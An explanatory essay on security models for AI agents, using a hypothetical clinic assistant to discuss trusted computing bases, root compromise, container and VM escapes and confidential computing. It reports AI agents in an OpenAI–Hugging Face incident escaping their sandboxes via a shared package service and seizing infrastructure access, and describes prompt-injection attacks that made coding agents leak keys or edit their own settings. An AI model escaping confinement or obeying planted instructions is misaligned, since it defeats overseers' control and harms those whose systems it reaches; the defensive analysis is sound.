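# What a security model for an AI system cannot defend: compromised hosts, operators and dependencies, and how to state the limits

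## What a security model promises and what it takes for granted

Computer security means keeping a computer's data and actions within rules its owners have set, even when somebody is trying to break them. It applies to AI systems as it does to other software, because a language model is a program that runs on an ordinary machine and reads ordinary files. Many models now also use tools to search records, send messages or run commands. An agent is a system in which a model does this in a loop, choosing its own next action.

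A security model defines what "secure" means for an AI system. It consists of the property the system protects (for example, that certain files stay private), the adversary it protects against (described by what that person can reach and do), and the assumptions about machines, people and code that must be true for the protection to work.

A hypothetical clinic runs its own AI assistant, using an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone may copy and run) on a server in its own building. Doctors and receptionists use it to look up patient records, draft referral letters and book appointments. A gateway process, a program written by the clinic's contractor, stands between the model and everything else. It checks staff logins, passes questions to the model and carries out the actions the model requests. It also has a tool allowlist (a fixed list of permitted actions), an output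 filter that searches replies for content that should not go out, and an approval step that requires a clinician to confirm anything risky, such as sending a record to another hospital. The server encrypts its stored access keys, keeps an audit log on its own disk and communicates with staff computers over TLS, the encryption protocol used for secure web pages. Three administrators have full control of the server, and its software loads about 300 packages that other people wrote.

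### The claim as a conditional

Here is one claim the clinic might make about this assistant.

- Property P: the assistant sends no patient record outside the clinic unless a clinician has approved that transfer.
- Adversary V: a person who can put text in front of the model, for instance in an emailed letter, and can send network traffic to the server, but has no account on it.
- Assumption A1: the operating system lets the model reach files, tools and the network only through the gateway.
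- Assumption A2: the gateway, with every package it loads, does what the contractor intended.
- Assumption A3: the administrators follow the clinic's rules.
- Assumption A4: the approving clinician sees the true recipient and reads the request before agreeing.
- Assumption A5: the server's hardware works as its makers describe.

The clinic's claim is that if A1 to A5 all hold, then P holds against V. The general form is (A1 ∧ A2 ∧ … ∧ An) → P against V. A conditional like this is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the clinic's claim can be correct on a day when the assistant is leaking records. Suppose one of the 300 packages contains hostile code. A2 is then false, and the security model no longer gives any reason to think the records are safe. They may still be safe, perhaps because the hostile code is after something else, or because a firewall not included in the claim happens to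 block it.

A false assumption invalidates only the claims that depend on it. If clinicians approve transfers without reading them, A4 is false and the claim about outgoing records no longer holds, but a separate claim that strangers cannot log in still does. This is a good reason to write several narrow claims, each with its own assumptions, instead of one broad claim.

Whether a condition counts as an assumption or as part of the adversary's description is partly a matter of bookkeeping. A security model can state "No attacker administers the server" as an assumption or as a limit on V without changing the claim, but it has to state it somewhere.

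### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

Much of the vocabulary for the parts that A1 and A2 describe comes from the US military. Around 1970 the Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it asked a panel of specialists what that would take. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), concentrated on a user with a legitimate account who writes programs to seize control of the operating system. Existing machines could not withstand such a user because their designers had assumed that any violation would be an accident and had built controls to catch accidents.

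Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

- It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the monitor, the monitor's verdicts are worthless.
- It must always be invoked. Any program that skips the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards as the monitor.
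- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise they have no way of knowing that it works in every case.

The report applies these requirements to the Honeywell 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory. But the program had to call the operating system to read or write anything, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. GCOS III itself was too large to serve as the reference monitor, because with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for a complete analysis. As evidence that the system could be tampered with, Anderson simply cites the number of exercises in which testers had already broken in.

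Even a perfect reference monitor depends on things outside it. Anderson's report says the concept assumes that the system identifies every user correctly at all times, that guards and locks protect the equipment, and that nobody can interfere with communications between users and the machine. The report adds elsewhere that everyone who designs or maintains the software must be reliable, because any of them could leave a hidden way in (a "trap door").

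The US Department of Defense (1985) later built the concept into its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, a standard for grading computer systems that was first published in 1983 and is better known as the Orange Book. The standard had to cover systems with no small, separate monitor, so it uses the term trusted computing base (TCB) for whatever enforces the policy, whether that is a compact kernel or the entire machine. The TCB includes every part of the system that helps to uphold the policy or to keep programs and data isolated from one another. Designers have to draw its boundary so that the parts outside "need not be trusted to maintain protection". This amounts to a test. If compromising a part could break the policy, that part is in the TCB, whether or not anyone has listed it there. The Orange Book applies the term to hardware, firmware and software. The same test also includes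 people, since an administrator who can rewrite the software can break whatever it enforces.

AI applications mostly enforce their rules in their own code, and the Orange Book covers this case. When application software enforces the policy, the TCB includes both that software and every part of the operating system it needs to do so. The clinic's TCB therefore includes the gateway and the parts of the operating system that the gateway relies on to enforce the policy. The standard also requires continuous protection of the enforcing mechanisms against unauthorised change, and states that no system can be "truly secure" without it.

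"Trusted" in this vocabulary records a dependence. A part is trusted if the policy can break when the part misbehaves, and it is trustworthy if there is good evidence that it will behave. Every program on the Honeywell machine trusted GCOS III, which had done very little to deserve it. The Orange Book tries to bring the two together by making builders document the basis for trusting each mechanism, in a form that outsiders can examine. Break-in tests supply evidence of a lopsided kind. A team that gets in has found a flaw. If it fails to get in, Anderson writes, all that anyone can say is that the security state of the system is unknown. (No team that the panel knew of had failed.)

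### Boundaries, and measures that only slow an attacker

A security boundary is the interface through which the untrusted parts of a system make requests to the trusted computing base (TCB). On an ordinary computer, it is the set of calls that applications can make to the operating system's kernel. To enforce the security policy, the TCB has to check every request that crosses the boundary and reject any that the policy forbids, however often or cleverly the adversary asks.

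Many useful measures fall short of that. Filtering for suspicious patterns and training a model to refuse bad requests, for example, only lower the share of attacks that succeed. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) considers a monitor that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time and points out that an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. If attempts succeed independently, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches one half at 69 attempts and 95% at about 300. Real attackers can succeed sooner, because they can search systematically for inputs the monitor gets wrong. Such a measure is still worth having, because it turns away people who try once or twice and gives defenders time to notice those who persist. But it cannot justify a claim that P holds against V when V can keep trying.

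Boundaries fail too, usually where nobody checked. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for human approval before running many of the commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but it ran the network utility ping without asking. Christodorescu and colleagues describe how instructions hidden in a code file could get the agent to read secret keys and leak them through the address lookup that ping triggers. Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, could edit its own settings file, so hidden instructions could add commands to the list it ran automatically. This violates Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof.

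### Where the model stands

Both attacks used prompt injection, in which an outsider places text where a model will read it and the model acts on it as if its user had written it. The weakness is hard to remove because a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, three American universities and several other companies, therefore treats the model as an untrusted component, with no assumptions about its behaviour or its resistance to manipulation. The adversary controls some of the web pages, documents or tool outputs that the agent reads, and needs neither access to the model's internals nor an earlier break-in. The TCB consists of the host operating system, the mechanisms that isolate the agent, the policy, and the reference monitor that permits or rejects each action. If the model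 requests a forbidden action and the monitor blocks it, no violation has occurred. The paper also counts the model as a possible attacker of the TCB, so every interface the model can reach must withstand hostile use, much as a kernel must handle arbitrary calls from a hostile program.

Christodorescu and colleagues, whose group overlaps with the position paper's, are more pessimistic. They describe an agent's TCB as probabilistic because it is built on the language model itself. Provable defences, they write, generally start from a security assumption, such as a TCB that the attacker cannot tamper with (in systems security) or the difficulty of factoring large numbers (in cryptography). They find it unclear what the assumption could be for AI agents, and they call provable defences on a probabilistic base "challenging—perhaps impossible".

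The two positions are less opposed than they look, because what belongs in the TCB depends on the property. "No record leaves without approval" concerns an action and its recipient, and a reference monitor can check both without understanding medicine. For that property, the clinic can leave the model outside the TCB and adopt the position paper's assumptions. "The summary mentions every allergy in the record" is a property that no allowlist can check. A manipulated or mistaken model will break it, so the model is inside the TCB for that property, even if the diagram places it outside. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* excludes hallucination and deception by models from its scope, and treats as an open problem whether a written policy captures what its writers wanted. It also warns against having a second model write the policy or judge the requests, because that puts a probabilistic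 component back into the TCB.

The position paper considers the objection that a capable enough model will break out of any confinement, using the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026 as its test case. OpenAI was running agents in internal training and evaluation with some model-level safeguards switched off. Each run had its own isolated environment, but the runs shared one service for fetching software packages. The agents used that service to pass messages between runs and get around the limits on their network access. They went on to compromise the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed them. The paper attributes the incident to incomplete mediation, because the package service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf and nothing checked those requests, and argues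 that the incident does not prove containment is hopeless. This interpretation seems right, though it was made in hindsight, and the paper concedes that containment is hard to build and validate when it depends on large general-purpose services. By the Orange Book's test, the package service was part of the TCB as soon as it could reach the internet.

### The clinic's controls and what each relies on

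Published designs for agent software differ in how much they list as trusted. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) includes the policy engine, the mediation layer, the sandbox controls and the audit subsystem in the trusted computing base (TCB) and excludes the model. It does not list the host operating system, the hardware or any administrator, although the design relies on the underlying operating system for isolation. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) has a much broader list for an agent runtime, which includes the host operating system, the Python interpreter, the storage backend, the human who approves requests, any administrator with direct access to the database and, when the graphical interface is on, the whole supply chain of packages behind it. Zhang also states that a refusal by the runtime proves only that it denied one particular action that passed through it, and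 proves nothing about other effects on the host.

The table does for the clinic roughly what Zhang does for his runtime. Every control in it relies on the server's hardware, its operating system, the three administrators and the packages that the relevant program loads. The last column lists what else each control needs.

| Control | Purpose | Further parts it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Staff logins | Keep strangers out and tell staff apart | The gateway's login code; the stored password records; the computers on which staff type their passwords |
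| Tool allowlist | Limit the model to listed actions | The gateway's checking code; the file that holds the list; isolation that leaves the model no route around the gateway |
| Output filter | Stop replies with forbidden content | The filter's rules; a gateway that applies them to every reply; content in a form the rules recognise |
| Human approval | Put a clinician's decision before each risky action | A gateway that really waits; a screen that shows the true action and recipient; the clinician's attention and honesty |
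| Encrypted stored keys | Make a stolen disk useless | The encryption code; the place where the master key sits |
| Local audit log | Record who did what | A gateway that reports every event; the log file and its disk; the server's clock |
| TLS to users | Keep people on the network from reading or altering traffic | The server's private key; the certificate authorities that vouch for it; the staff computers |

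The gateway is the clinic's reference monitor, so it can be judged by the requirements Anderson applied to GCOS III. It meets the requirement to be always invoked only if the operating system blocks every other route to the tools and the network, which is assumption A1. It is not fully tamper-proof, because any of the three administrators can edit the allowlist, although the model cannot if the file permissions are right. It fails the requirement to be small enough to analyze, because nobody at the clinic has read the 300 packages and nobody will.

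The more packages there are, the more likely it is that at least one turns hostile. Suppose, for illustration, that each package independently has a one in a thousand chance of turning hostile in a given year. The chance that at least one of the 300 does so is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. This is the chance that A2 fails and the claim no longer holds; the chance of an actual leak may be much lower. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an assessment of this kind gives guarantees only for a given set of components, so a change in the TCB requires a new assessment. Strictly, a clinic that installs package updates every week would have to repeat the assessment every week.

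The parts that all seven controls share also limit how well the controls can back one another up. A stranger on the network who steals a receptionist's password must still get past the allowlist and the approval step. But an attacker with root access, the highest administrative privilege on the server, works at a level below all seven controls and can get around each one.

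## What fails when an attacker has root access on the host

A program on the clinic's server can do very little by itself. To open a file, send a packet or read the time, it makes a system call, which is a request that the operating system's kernel carries out for it. Root access gives its holder control over the layer that answers those requests. On an ordinary Linux server, someone with root can:

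- read the memory of any running program, including passwords and keys in use at that moment
- replace any program or its settings and restart it
- load code into the kernel that intercepts system calls, so that a program asking for one file receives another
- change or delete any file, and set the clock to any time

Administrators can configure Linux to block some of this, for instance by rejecting kernel code without an approved signature. This makes an attack harder, but the attacker is targeting the same kernel that enforces the restriction.

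The clinic's three administrators already have root because their jobs require it. An intruder can get it by breaking into an ordinary account and then exploiting a flaw in the kernel. AWS's *"Dirty Frag" and other issues in Amazon Linux kernels* (2026) describes such flaws, which let a local user on some common configurations reach kernel memory and raise their own privileges. Malware running under an administrator's account has root, and so does an agent started with administrator rights. One successful prompt injection against such an agent can give an outsider everything on the list above.

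Microsoft's 2000 essay *10 Immutable Laws of Security* is the best-known statement of what an attacker gains with root access. Its second law is that if a "bad guy" can alter the operating system on your computer, it is not your computer anymore. The essay's reasoning is that an operating system is a set of files that manage accounts, passwords and permissions, so whoever can change those files controls all of those functions. The sixth law is that a computer is only as secure as its administrator is trustworthy.

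The first law has held up less well than the second. Under the first, a computer stops being yours once an attacker persuades you to run his program. That was literally true of Windows 98, where, as TechNet Magazine's *Revisiting the 10 Immutable Laws of Security, Part 1* explains, any program had full control of the machine. Later systems confine programs, and the law in Microsoft's *The immutable laws of security* is now only that the computer is not "solely" yours. The second law needed no such softening, and Microsoft has widened it to cover identity systems, security tools and anything else with root-level access. For the clinic, that includes any backup program or virus scanner that runs as root, and each one it installs becomes part of the trusted computing base (TCB).

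### The clinic's controls, one at a time

Suppose an intruder has root on the clinic's server, and a receptionist asks the assistant to send a referral letter to a hospital.

TLS protects a user's question only until it reaches the server, where the gateway has to decrypt it to use it. An intruder with root access can read the decrypted text in the gateway's memory, and can read or change the reply before the server encrypts it. He can also copy the server's private key and use it to impersonate the server from another machine.

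The gateway then checks the login by comparing the password with a stored record. The intruder can capture the password as it arrives, add his own account or alter the comparison so that it always succeeds. Codes sent to a phone do not help much, because the gateway issues a session token (a temporary pass that spares the user from logging in again) after a successful login, and the intruder can take that.

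Next, the question goes to the model. The intruder can change the answers by altering the weights or the standing instructions sent with each question. Copying the weights would do the clinic little harm, because its model is open-weight and anyone can download it. The harm would be greater if the clinic had trained the model further on its own patient records, because the new weights might reveal parts of those records. A company with a proprietary model would lose exclusive control of its main asset.

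When the model requests an action, the gateway checks it against the tool allowlist. With root access, the intruder can edit the list or bypass it by querying the patient database directly with the gateway's credentials. If he bypasses it, the gateway still checks the model's requests correctly, but it never checks his queries. This violates Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor always be invoked.

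Sending a record requires a clinician's approval. The intruder can write "approved" into the gateway's memory, or display the hospital's address on the approval screen while sending the record somewhere else. A clinician who reads the request carefully and follows every rule can still be deceived by the false address.

The output filter checks only the replies that the gateway passes to it. An attacker with root access can switch the filter off or send the content by another route.

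The gateway needs an access key to contact the hospital. The clinic encrypts its keys on disk, but the gateway must decrypt a key into memory to use it, and the intruder can read it there. Hiding the key elsewhere on the server does not solve this. As Microsoft puts it in the seventh law, the software can find the key, so a sufficiently motivated attacker can too. The encryption still protects the keys if a burglar steals the disk while the server is off.

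Finally, the gateway writes an entry in the audit log. The intruder can suppress that entry, edit it to blame a clinician, or set the clock back so that the entry has the wrong date.

The table lists the losses for each control under the three usual security headings: confidentiality (keeping information from people who should not see it), integrity (keeping data and actions correct) and availability (keeping the system working when people need it).

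| Control | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff logins | Passwords in use | Knowledge of who is acting | Staff access to the assistant |
| Tool allowlist | Records the tools can reach | Limits on what actions run | Permitted actions |
| Output filter | Content it should hold back | Wording of replies | Delivery of replies |
| Human approval | Details shown on the approval screen | Link between what the clinician agreed to and what happens | Delivery of requests to clinicians |
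| Encrypted stored keys | The keys themselves | Genuineness of messages sent with them | The clinic's access to outside services |
| TLS to users | Questions and replies | Questions and replies | The connection |
| Local audit log | Staff activity, and any patient details in the entries | The record of events | The log file |
| Model weights | Anything private in further training | The model's answers | The model |

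The availability column is the least informative, because an attacker with root can switch off the server. Integrity losses are the hardest to notice, because the assistant may keep working normally for months.

### Why a program cannot defend itself from its host

All eight fail because a check is a computation, and whoever controls the machine controls its result. The gateway takes a request r, a policy p and some stored facts s (such as who is logged in), computes a verdict D(r, p, s) and acts on it. An attacker with root can change D by replacing the program, change p or s by editing files or memory, or ignore the verdict and carry out the action directly, and a more sophisticated D would prevent none of these.

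The same argument applies when a program tries to prove to another party that it is unmodified. Suppose the hospital accepts referrals only from an unmodified gateway. It sends a random challenge c, and the gateway replies with f(k, c), where k is a secret key stored on the clinic's server. An intruder with root can read k and the code for f, so his modified gateway can compute the same reply. In general, if all the data the unmodified program uses is on the host, an intruder with root can obtain it and send any message that program could send, so the hospital cannot tell the two programs apart by their messages. Telling them apart would require a secret that root cannot read, which trusted execution environments (TEEs), hardware-protected areas of a processor, aim to provide.

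This claim is about what is possible, so it does not rule out measures that make an attack slow or expensive. Root access also does not help an attacker break encryption, so an encrypted file whose decryption key has never been on the server is as safe from an attacker with root as from anyone else.

Several designs move the check further from the agent. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that even leading governance tools for agents run in the same process as the agent they govern. Their paper, *AgentKernel*, proposes a separate mandatory layer with hooks in the operating system's kernel. This improves protection against a manipulated agent, which can no longer reach the code that checks it. But the ordinary kernel still controls memory and isolation, so an attacker with root can still compromise the new layer.

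A program can check its own integrity by computing a fingerprint of its files and stopping if the fingerprint has changed. An attacker with root can delete the check, or intercept the system call that reads the files and return the originals while an altered copy runs. Self-checks still catch disk errors, botched updates and malware that wasn't written with that program in mind.

Obfuscation scrambles a program so that the keys or rules inside it are hard to find. Microsoft acknowledges that some methods of hiding keys are "quite good". These methods slow an attacker down, which may be enough if the clinic will discover the intruder in the morning, but they help much less against an attacker who can copy the program and take the time to study it at home.

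Endpoint monitoring is software on the host that watches for suspicious behaviour. One example is grith, which scores an AI agent's system calls before the kernel acts on them. Grith's *The threat model* excludes an attacker who has taken over the user's account, because he can do anything the user can, "including stopping grith". Its entry for root reads "Same, more so." Monitoring is most useful before the attacker gets root, when it may catch him trying. He also can't reach an alert that has already gone to another machine. A regular "all is well" signal is less reliable than it looks, because an attacker with root can stop the monitor and keep sending the signal.

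A hardware security module is a separate device that stores a key and performs operations with it without ever releasing it. An intruder with root on the host cannot copy the key but can still use it, because the module cannot distinguish the intruder's requests from the gateway's. NanoClaw's *Security model*, the documentation for a system that connects agents to chat platforms, describes the same division for a compromised agent, which can use the keys it has been granted but cannot copy them because they are kept in a vault outside its container. The vault is on the host, however, so it offers no protection against root there. A separate module still offers some, because the misuse stops when the clinic disconnects the server and the module can limit the rate of signing until then. If it allows ten signatures a minute, an intruder who stays for three hours gets at most 1,800.

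### What survives, and when the harm happens

A separate module helps because the host does not control it. The same is true of everything else that survives a host compromise.

An attacker with root access cannot read data that was encrypted before it reached the host, provided the key is kept elsewhere. If the clinic stored a hospital's encrypted archive on its server, an intruder could delete the archive but not read it. The assistant could not read it either, so this kind of encryption suits backups and files in transit but does not protect records that the model has to summarise.

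Records sent to another machine before the compromise also survive and are still good evidence. Later records contain whatever the intruder chose to send. Microsoft's original essay recommended keeping system A's audit log on system B and giving the two systems different administrators.

Limits also hold if another machine enforces them. A firewall on separate hardware can block connections to anywhere but the hospital, and the hospital's server can accept no more than, say, 20 referrals a day from the clinic. An intruder with root on the clinic's server would have to break into those machines separately to remove the limits. He could still misuse what they permit, for example by sending 20 false referrals a day.

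Credentials that expire limit what an attacker can do after he is removed from the host. If the hospital issues access tokens that last 15 minutes, a stolen token stops working within 15 minutes of the clinic removing him, as long as he cannot renew it from elsewhere. The hospital has to check the expiry against its own clock, since an attacker with root access can change the clinic's.

How much these measures help depends on when the harm occurs. Actions that the controls blocked before the intruder arrived stay blocked, but the intruder can read all the old data still on the server. If the clinic keeps transcripts of conversations for R days and the intruder stays for D days, R + D days of transcripts are exposed. With three years of transcripts, a two-day intrusion exposes 1,097 days. With a 30-day limit, it exposes 32. Deleting old data before an intrusion is therefore one of the few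 measures that protect against root access without a second machine. Recordings of old network traffic are also partly protected. In its normal mode, the current version of TLS creates temporary keys for each session and then discards them, so stealing the server's long-term private key does not decrypt earlier sessions.

While the server is compromised, the clinic can rely only on limits enforced outside it. The server's own reports that nothing is wrong may be false.

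Removing the intruder does not undo the harm. The intruder still has any records they copied, stolen keys work until they expire or somebody revokes them, and changed programs and weights remain on the server. Cleaning the server with its own tools means trusting software the intruder may have changed, so it is safer to rebuild it from a copy made before the intrusion and replace every secret it has held. Choosing that copy requires knowing when the intrusion began, and an intruder with root access can falsify the dates on the server.

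### When the kernel is sound and the agent is not

Even when the kernel is uncompromised, the operating system may be unable to distinguish a harmful change from a legitimate one. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) examines whether standard Linux defences can protect an agent's "self-state", the files that hold its memory, instructions and configuration. The attacker has no direct access to the host and relies on prompt injection or similar techniques. The paper assumes that the attacker already controls the agent, but that the kernel and the defensive tools, which run under a different account from the agent's, can be trusted.

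The agent has to update some of these files, including its memory file, in its normal work. A defence that checks only metadata, such as the account, the file and the type of operation, must treat an attacker's change and a legitimate one the same way when their metadata is identical.

Chen and colleagues tried six ways of altering the agent's main memory file, including overwriting it, deleting it and swapping in another file under the same name. Marking the file read-only stopped three. Making root the file's owner stopped four, but the agent could still delete or replace the file because it controlled the folder. Three stronger measures stopped all six: a flag that makes a file unchangeable, and two Linux mechanisms, AppArmor and Landlock, that restrict which files a program can access. All three also blocked an update that the operator had approved.

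Detection involved a similar trade-off. The researchers compared detectors on 55 attack runs and 60 ordinary ones.

| Detector | What it looks for | Attacks flagged | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Any change to the files | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Activity matching fixed rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
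| Decision tree | Unusual file writes, learned from examples | 15 of the 23 it could judge | 3 of 60 |

AIDE raised false alarms on all 32 ordinary runs in which the agent updated its own files and on no other ordinary runs, so it was detecting updates rather than attacks. If one run in a hundred were an attack and these rates held, fewer than 2% of AIDE's alarms would be real. The decision tree raised far fewer false alarms, but it caught 15 of 55 attacks if the 32 it could not judge are counted as misses.

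The exact rates deserve some caution because the 60 ordinary runs were 20 scenarios repeated three times, all on one simplified agent, and the researchers carried out 20 of the 55 attacks directly instead of inducing the agent to do it. The pattern is more convincing because very different detectors ran into the same trade-off. Missing records do not explain the trade-off, since the operating system recorded which program had changed which file in all 21 of the induced attacks examined for this and in the 21 matching clean runs. Chen and colleagues suggest making self-state updates a separate decision, for example by sending them through a trusted broker, but did not test one.

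Backups kept under a separate account did better. They survived an attack that also tried to destroy them, while copies that the agent's own account could reach did not. In a further test, the separate copies restored the files after all eight kinds of corruption. Someone still has to choose which copy to restore, since a recent one may contain the corruption and an old one loses legitimate work. If the attacker has root, the backup has to be on another machine, because a separate account protects it only while the kernel enforces the separation.

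### Containers and virtual machines are nested hosts

Operators who expect an agent to misbehave often run it inside a container or a virtual machine. A container is a group of programs with its own view of files and network, but it shares the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware provided by a program called a hypervisor. Either one is a host inside another host. The outer host can normally read and change everything inside, but root access inside should give no power over the outer host. A claim that excludes "root on the host" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which host.

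Vercel, a cloud company, runs customers' code in a container inside a small virtual machine on a physical server, according to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*. Vercel treats only the virtual machine as the security boundary. It also enforces network limits outside the virtual machine and can add credentials to outgoing requests there, so an attacker with root inside the virtual machine has no direct control over either.

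AI systems make these boundaries harder to maintain because they need the host's graphics processors (GPUs). The NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects containers to them. *NVIDIAScape*, published by the security company Wiz in July 2025, describes a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. Whenever a container started, the toolkit ran a helper program on the host with high privileges. That program accepted settings from the container's image (the package of files from which the container starts), so whoever made the image could gain root access to the host. On a GPU server shared by several customers, the attacker could then access the other customers' data and models.

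Running a hostile image was enough to trigger the flaw, so a clinic that downloaded a ready-made model container could have been exposed even if its server was behind a firewall and unreachable from the internet. The helper program was part of the TCB and took input from the untrusted side without checking it. NVIDIA has fixed the flaw, but a year later the same toolkit had another. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, dates it to 1 July 2026 and gives it a severity score of 8.5. The toolkit checked something and used it a moment later, so an attacker could change it in between. The possible results include running code and gaining higher privileges. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists an updated version but no adequate workaround.

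Containers share a kernel with the host, so an attacker who can exploit a kernel flaw from inside a container may get root on the whole machine. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* cites a count of 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published so far in 2026. The count comes from Depthfirst, a security company that argues containers are no longer a security boundary. It doesn't show how many of those flaws would let an attacker out of a container. Most kernel bugs probably would not, but an attacker needs only one that does. Wiz also advises against relying on containers as the only form of isolation.

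Virtual machines are a stronger barrier because the code inside them does not use the host's kernel directly, but they still fail sometimes. SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* describes Januscape, a flaw in Linux's own hypervisor that mainly affected servers set up to run one virtual machine inside another. PwnEscape, a more serious flaw that followed in October 2026, was in the part of the host's kernel that handles network traffic from virtual machines. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports that a researcher used it to get from a virtual machine to root on the host.

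For the demonstration, the researcher ran the virtual machine software as root and without the extra confinement that production systems are supposed to use. Amazon said that its main cloud services were unaffected. Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reports that the research team showed a leak of host memory on Vercel's production systems, but achieved full takeover only on its own laboratory machines. Nobody had publicly established any malicious use. The team found the flaw in three days with less than $700 in queries to an AI model, which is perhaps more worrying than the demonstration itself.

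A customer renting a virtual machine could not fix PwnEscape from inside it. The provider had to update the host's kernel, usually with a restart, and the customer had to trust that the provider had done so. No program inside the virtual machine could confirm the update, because the host supplies every response such a program receives.

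## Using hardware to remove the host from the trusted base

Unlike an ordinary host, a trusted execution environment (TEE) lets a program keep a secret that the host's administrator is not meant to be able to read. On servers, a TEE usually protects a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes this as a separation between the cloud provider that runs the chip, the processor vendor that secures it, and the customer who controls the data.

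### From start-up to the release of secrets

AMD's design, SEV-SNP, treats the hypervisor as an adversary. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain it in detail and note that designs from other makers, such as Intel's TDX, differ mostly in names and firmware interfaces. The process has five steps:

1. A small security processor on the AMD chip generates an encryption key for the new virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller. The controller encrypts data on its way out to the memory modules and decrypts it on the way back. The hypervisor never holds the key, so an administrator who copies the memory gets ciphertext. Other hardware checks detect a hypervisor that swaps, replays or remaps pages of memory.
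2. While the host loads the virtual machine, the security processor computes a measurement, a fingerprint of everything loaded.
3. The running virtual machine requests an attestation report. The report contains the measurement, the firmware versions, settings such as whether debugging is on, and 64 bytes that the virtual machine chooses. The security processor signs it with a key derived from a secret fused into the chip at the factory.
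4. A verifier, which is a program the customer controls, checks that the signature leads back to AMD's root key. It should compare that root key with a copy it already has, since a network attacker could supply a false one. It then checks the contents of the report, because a valid signature proves only that the report came from genuine AMD hardware.
5. If everything matches, the customer sends the virtual machine its decryption keys and data.

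The measurement grows page by page. If H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint, each new page updates the measurement d as follows:

d_new = H(d_old, H(page), address, page type, permissions)

Changing one byte of one page, or loading the same pages in a different order, gives a different final value.

The virtual machine can use the 64 chosen bytes to tie the report to a particular connection. It creates a TLS key pair and puts a hash of the public key in those bytes, along with a random number from the verifier. The random number shows that the report is new, and the hash shows that the encrypted connection ends inside the measured virtual machine. The hospital could use this report to tell the clinic's real gateway from a modified one, because the AMD signing key is meant to be out of reach of all the host's software.

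The hypervisor can still stop the virtual machine or deny it resources, and it can see when the virtual machine hands over control and for how long. SEV-SNP does not guarantee availability, because no design can do so against someone who controls the machine's power.

### Extending the protection to GPUs

A language model runs mostly on GPUs, but a confidential virtual machine by itself protects only the memory attached to the main processor. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* that the hypervisor can still reach GPU memory and model weights. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode prevents this access by starting the GPU in a protected state and encrypting its links to the processor and to other GPUs.

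The GPU also produces its own attestation report. In *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), the virtual machine obtains a token from the GPU and includes it in the measurements that the processor signs, so a remote party can check both together.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much this protection slows workloads. They ran each workload with and without it on one server with Intel processors and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs.

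| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Answering queries on one GPU, with patched software | Under 1% |
| Answering queries with a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Answering queries with unpatched or badly configured software | 30–40% |

Most of the avoidable slowdown comes from sending many small commands to the GPU, because encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each one. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. Bundling the commands into one reduced this to 1.04 times. Bundling does not help with training, where encrypted traffic between GPUs causes all of the slowdown.

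These figures come from a single server, and both researchers work at Confidential.ai, a company that presumably benefits from low figures. They assumed the hardware was secure and did not measure start-up time. Bodea and colleagues measured it and found that a confidential virtual machine took about 18 seconds to boot. That delay matters for services that create agents on demand, but hardly at all for a clinic that starts its assistant once a week.

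### The clinic on a rented confidential machine

Suppose the clinic moves its assistant to a rented machine with both kinds of protection. The contractor builds an image containing the operating system, the gateway, the 300 packages and a hash of the model's weights, then works out the measurement m* that this image should produce. A small computer at the clinic acts as the verifier. It releases the key to the patient database only if:

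- the report's signature leads back to the chip maker's root key
- the measurement equals m*
- debugging is off
- the firmware is at least as new as the clinic's chosen minimum
- the report contains the verifier's latest random number and the hash of the gateway's TLS public key
- the GPU's own report passes a similar check

Staff browsers check the server's TLS certificate, not its attestation report, so the clinic must issue that certificate only for the key named in a report that has passed verification.

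An intruder with root on the host can no longer read passwords in the gateway's memory, edit the tool allowlist or mark a transfer as approved. He can still turn the machine off, delete the encrypted disk or replace it with an older copy, which could remove recent entries from the audit log. He can also see the size and timing of network packets, which a TEE does not hide.

If the clinic's three administrators can log in to the virtual machine as root, they can still do everything they could do before the move. To prevent this, the contractor has to leave administrator logins out of the image, and then every repair or update requires a new image and a new measurement.

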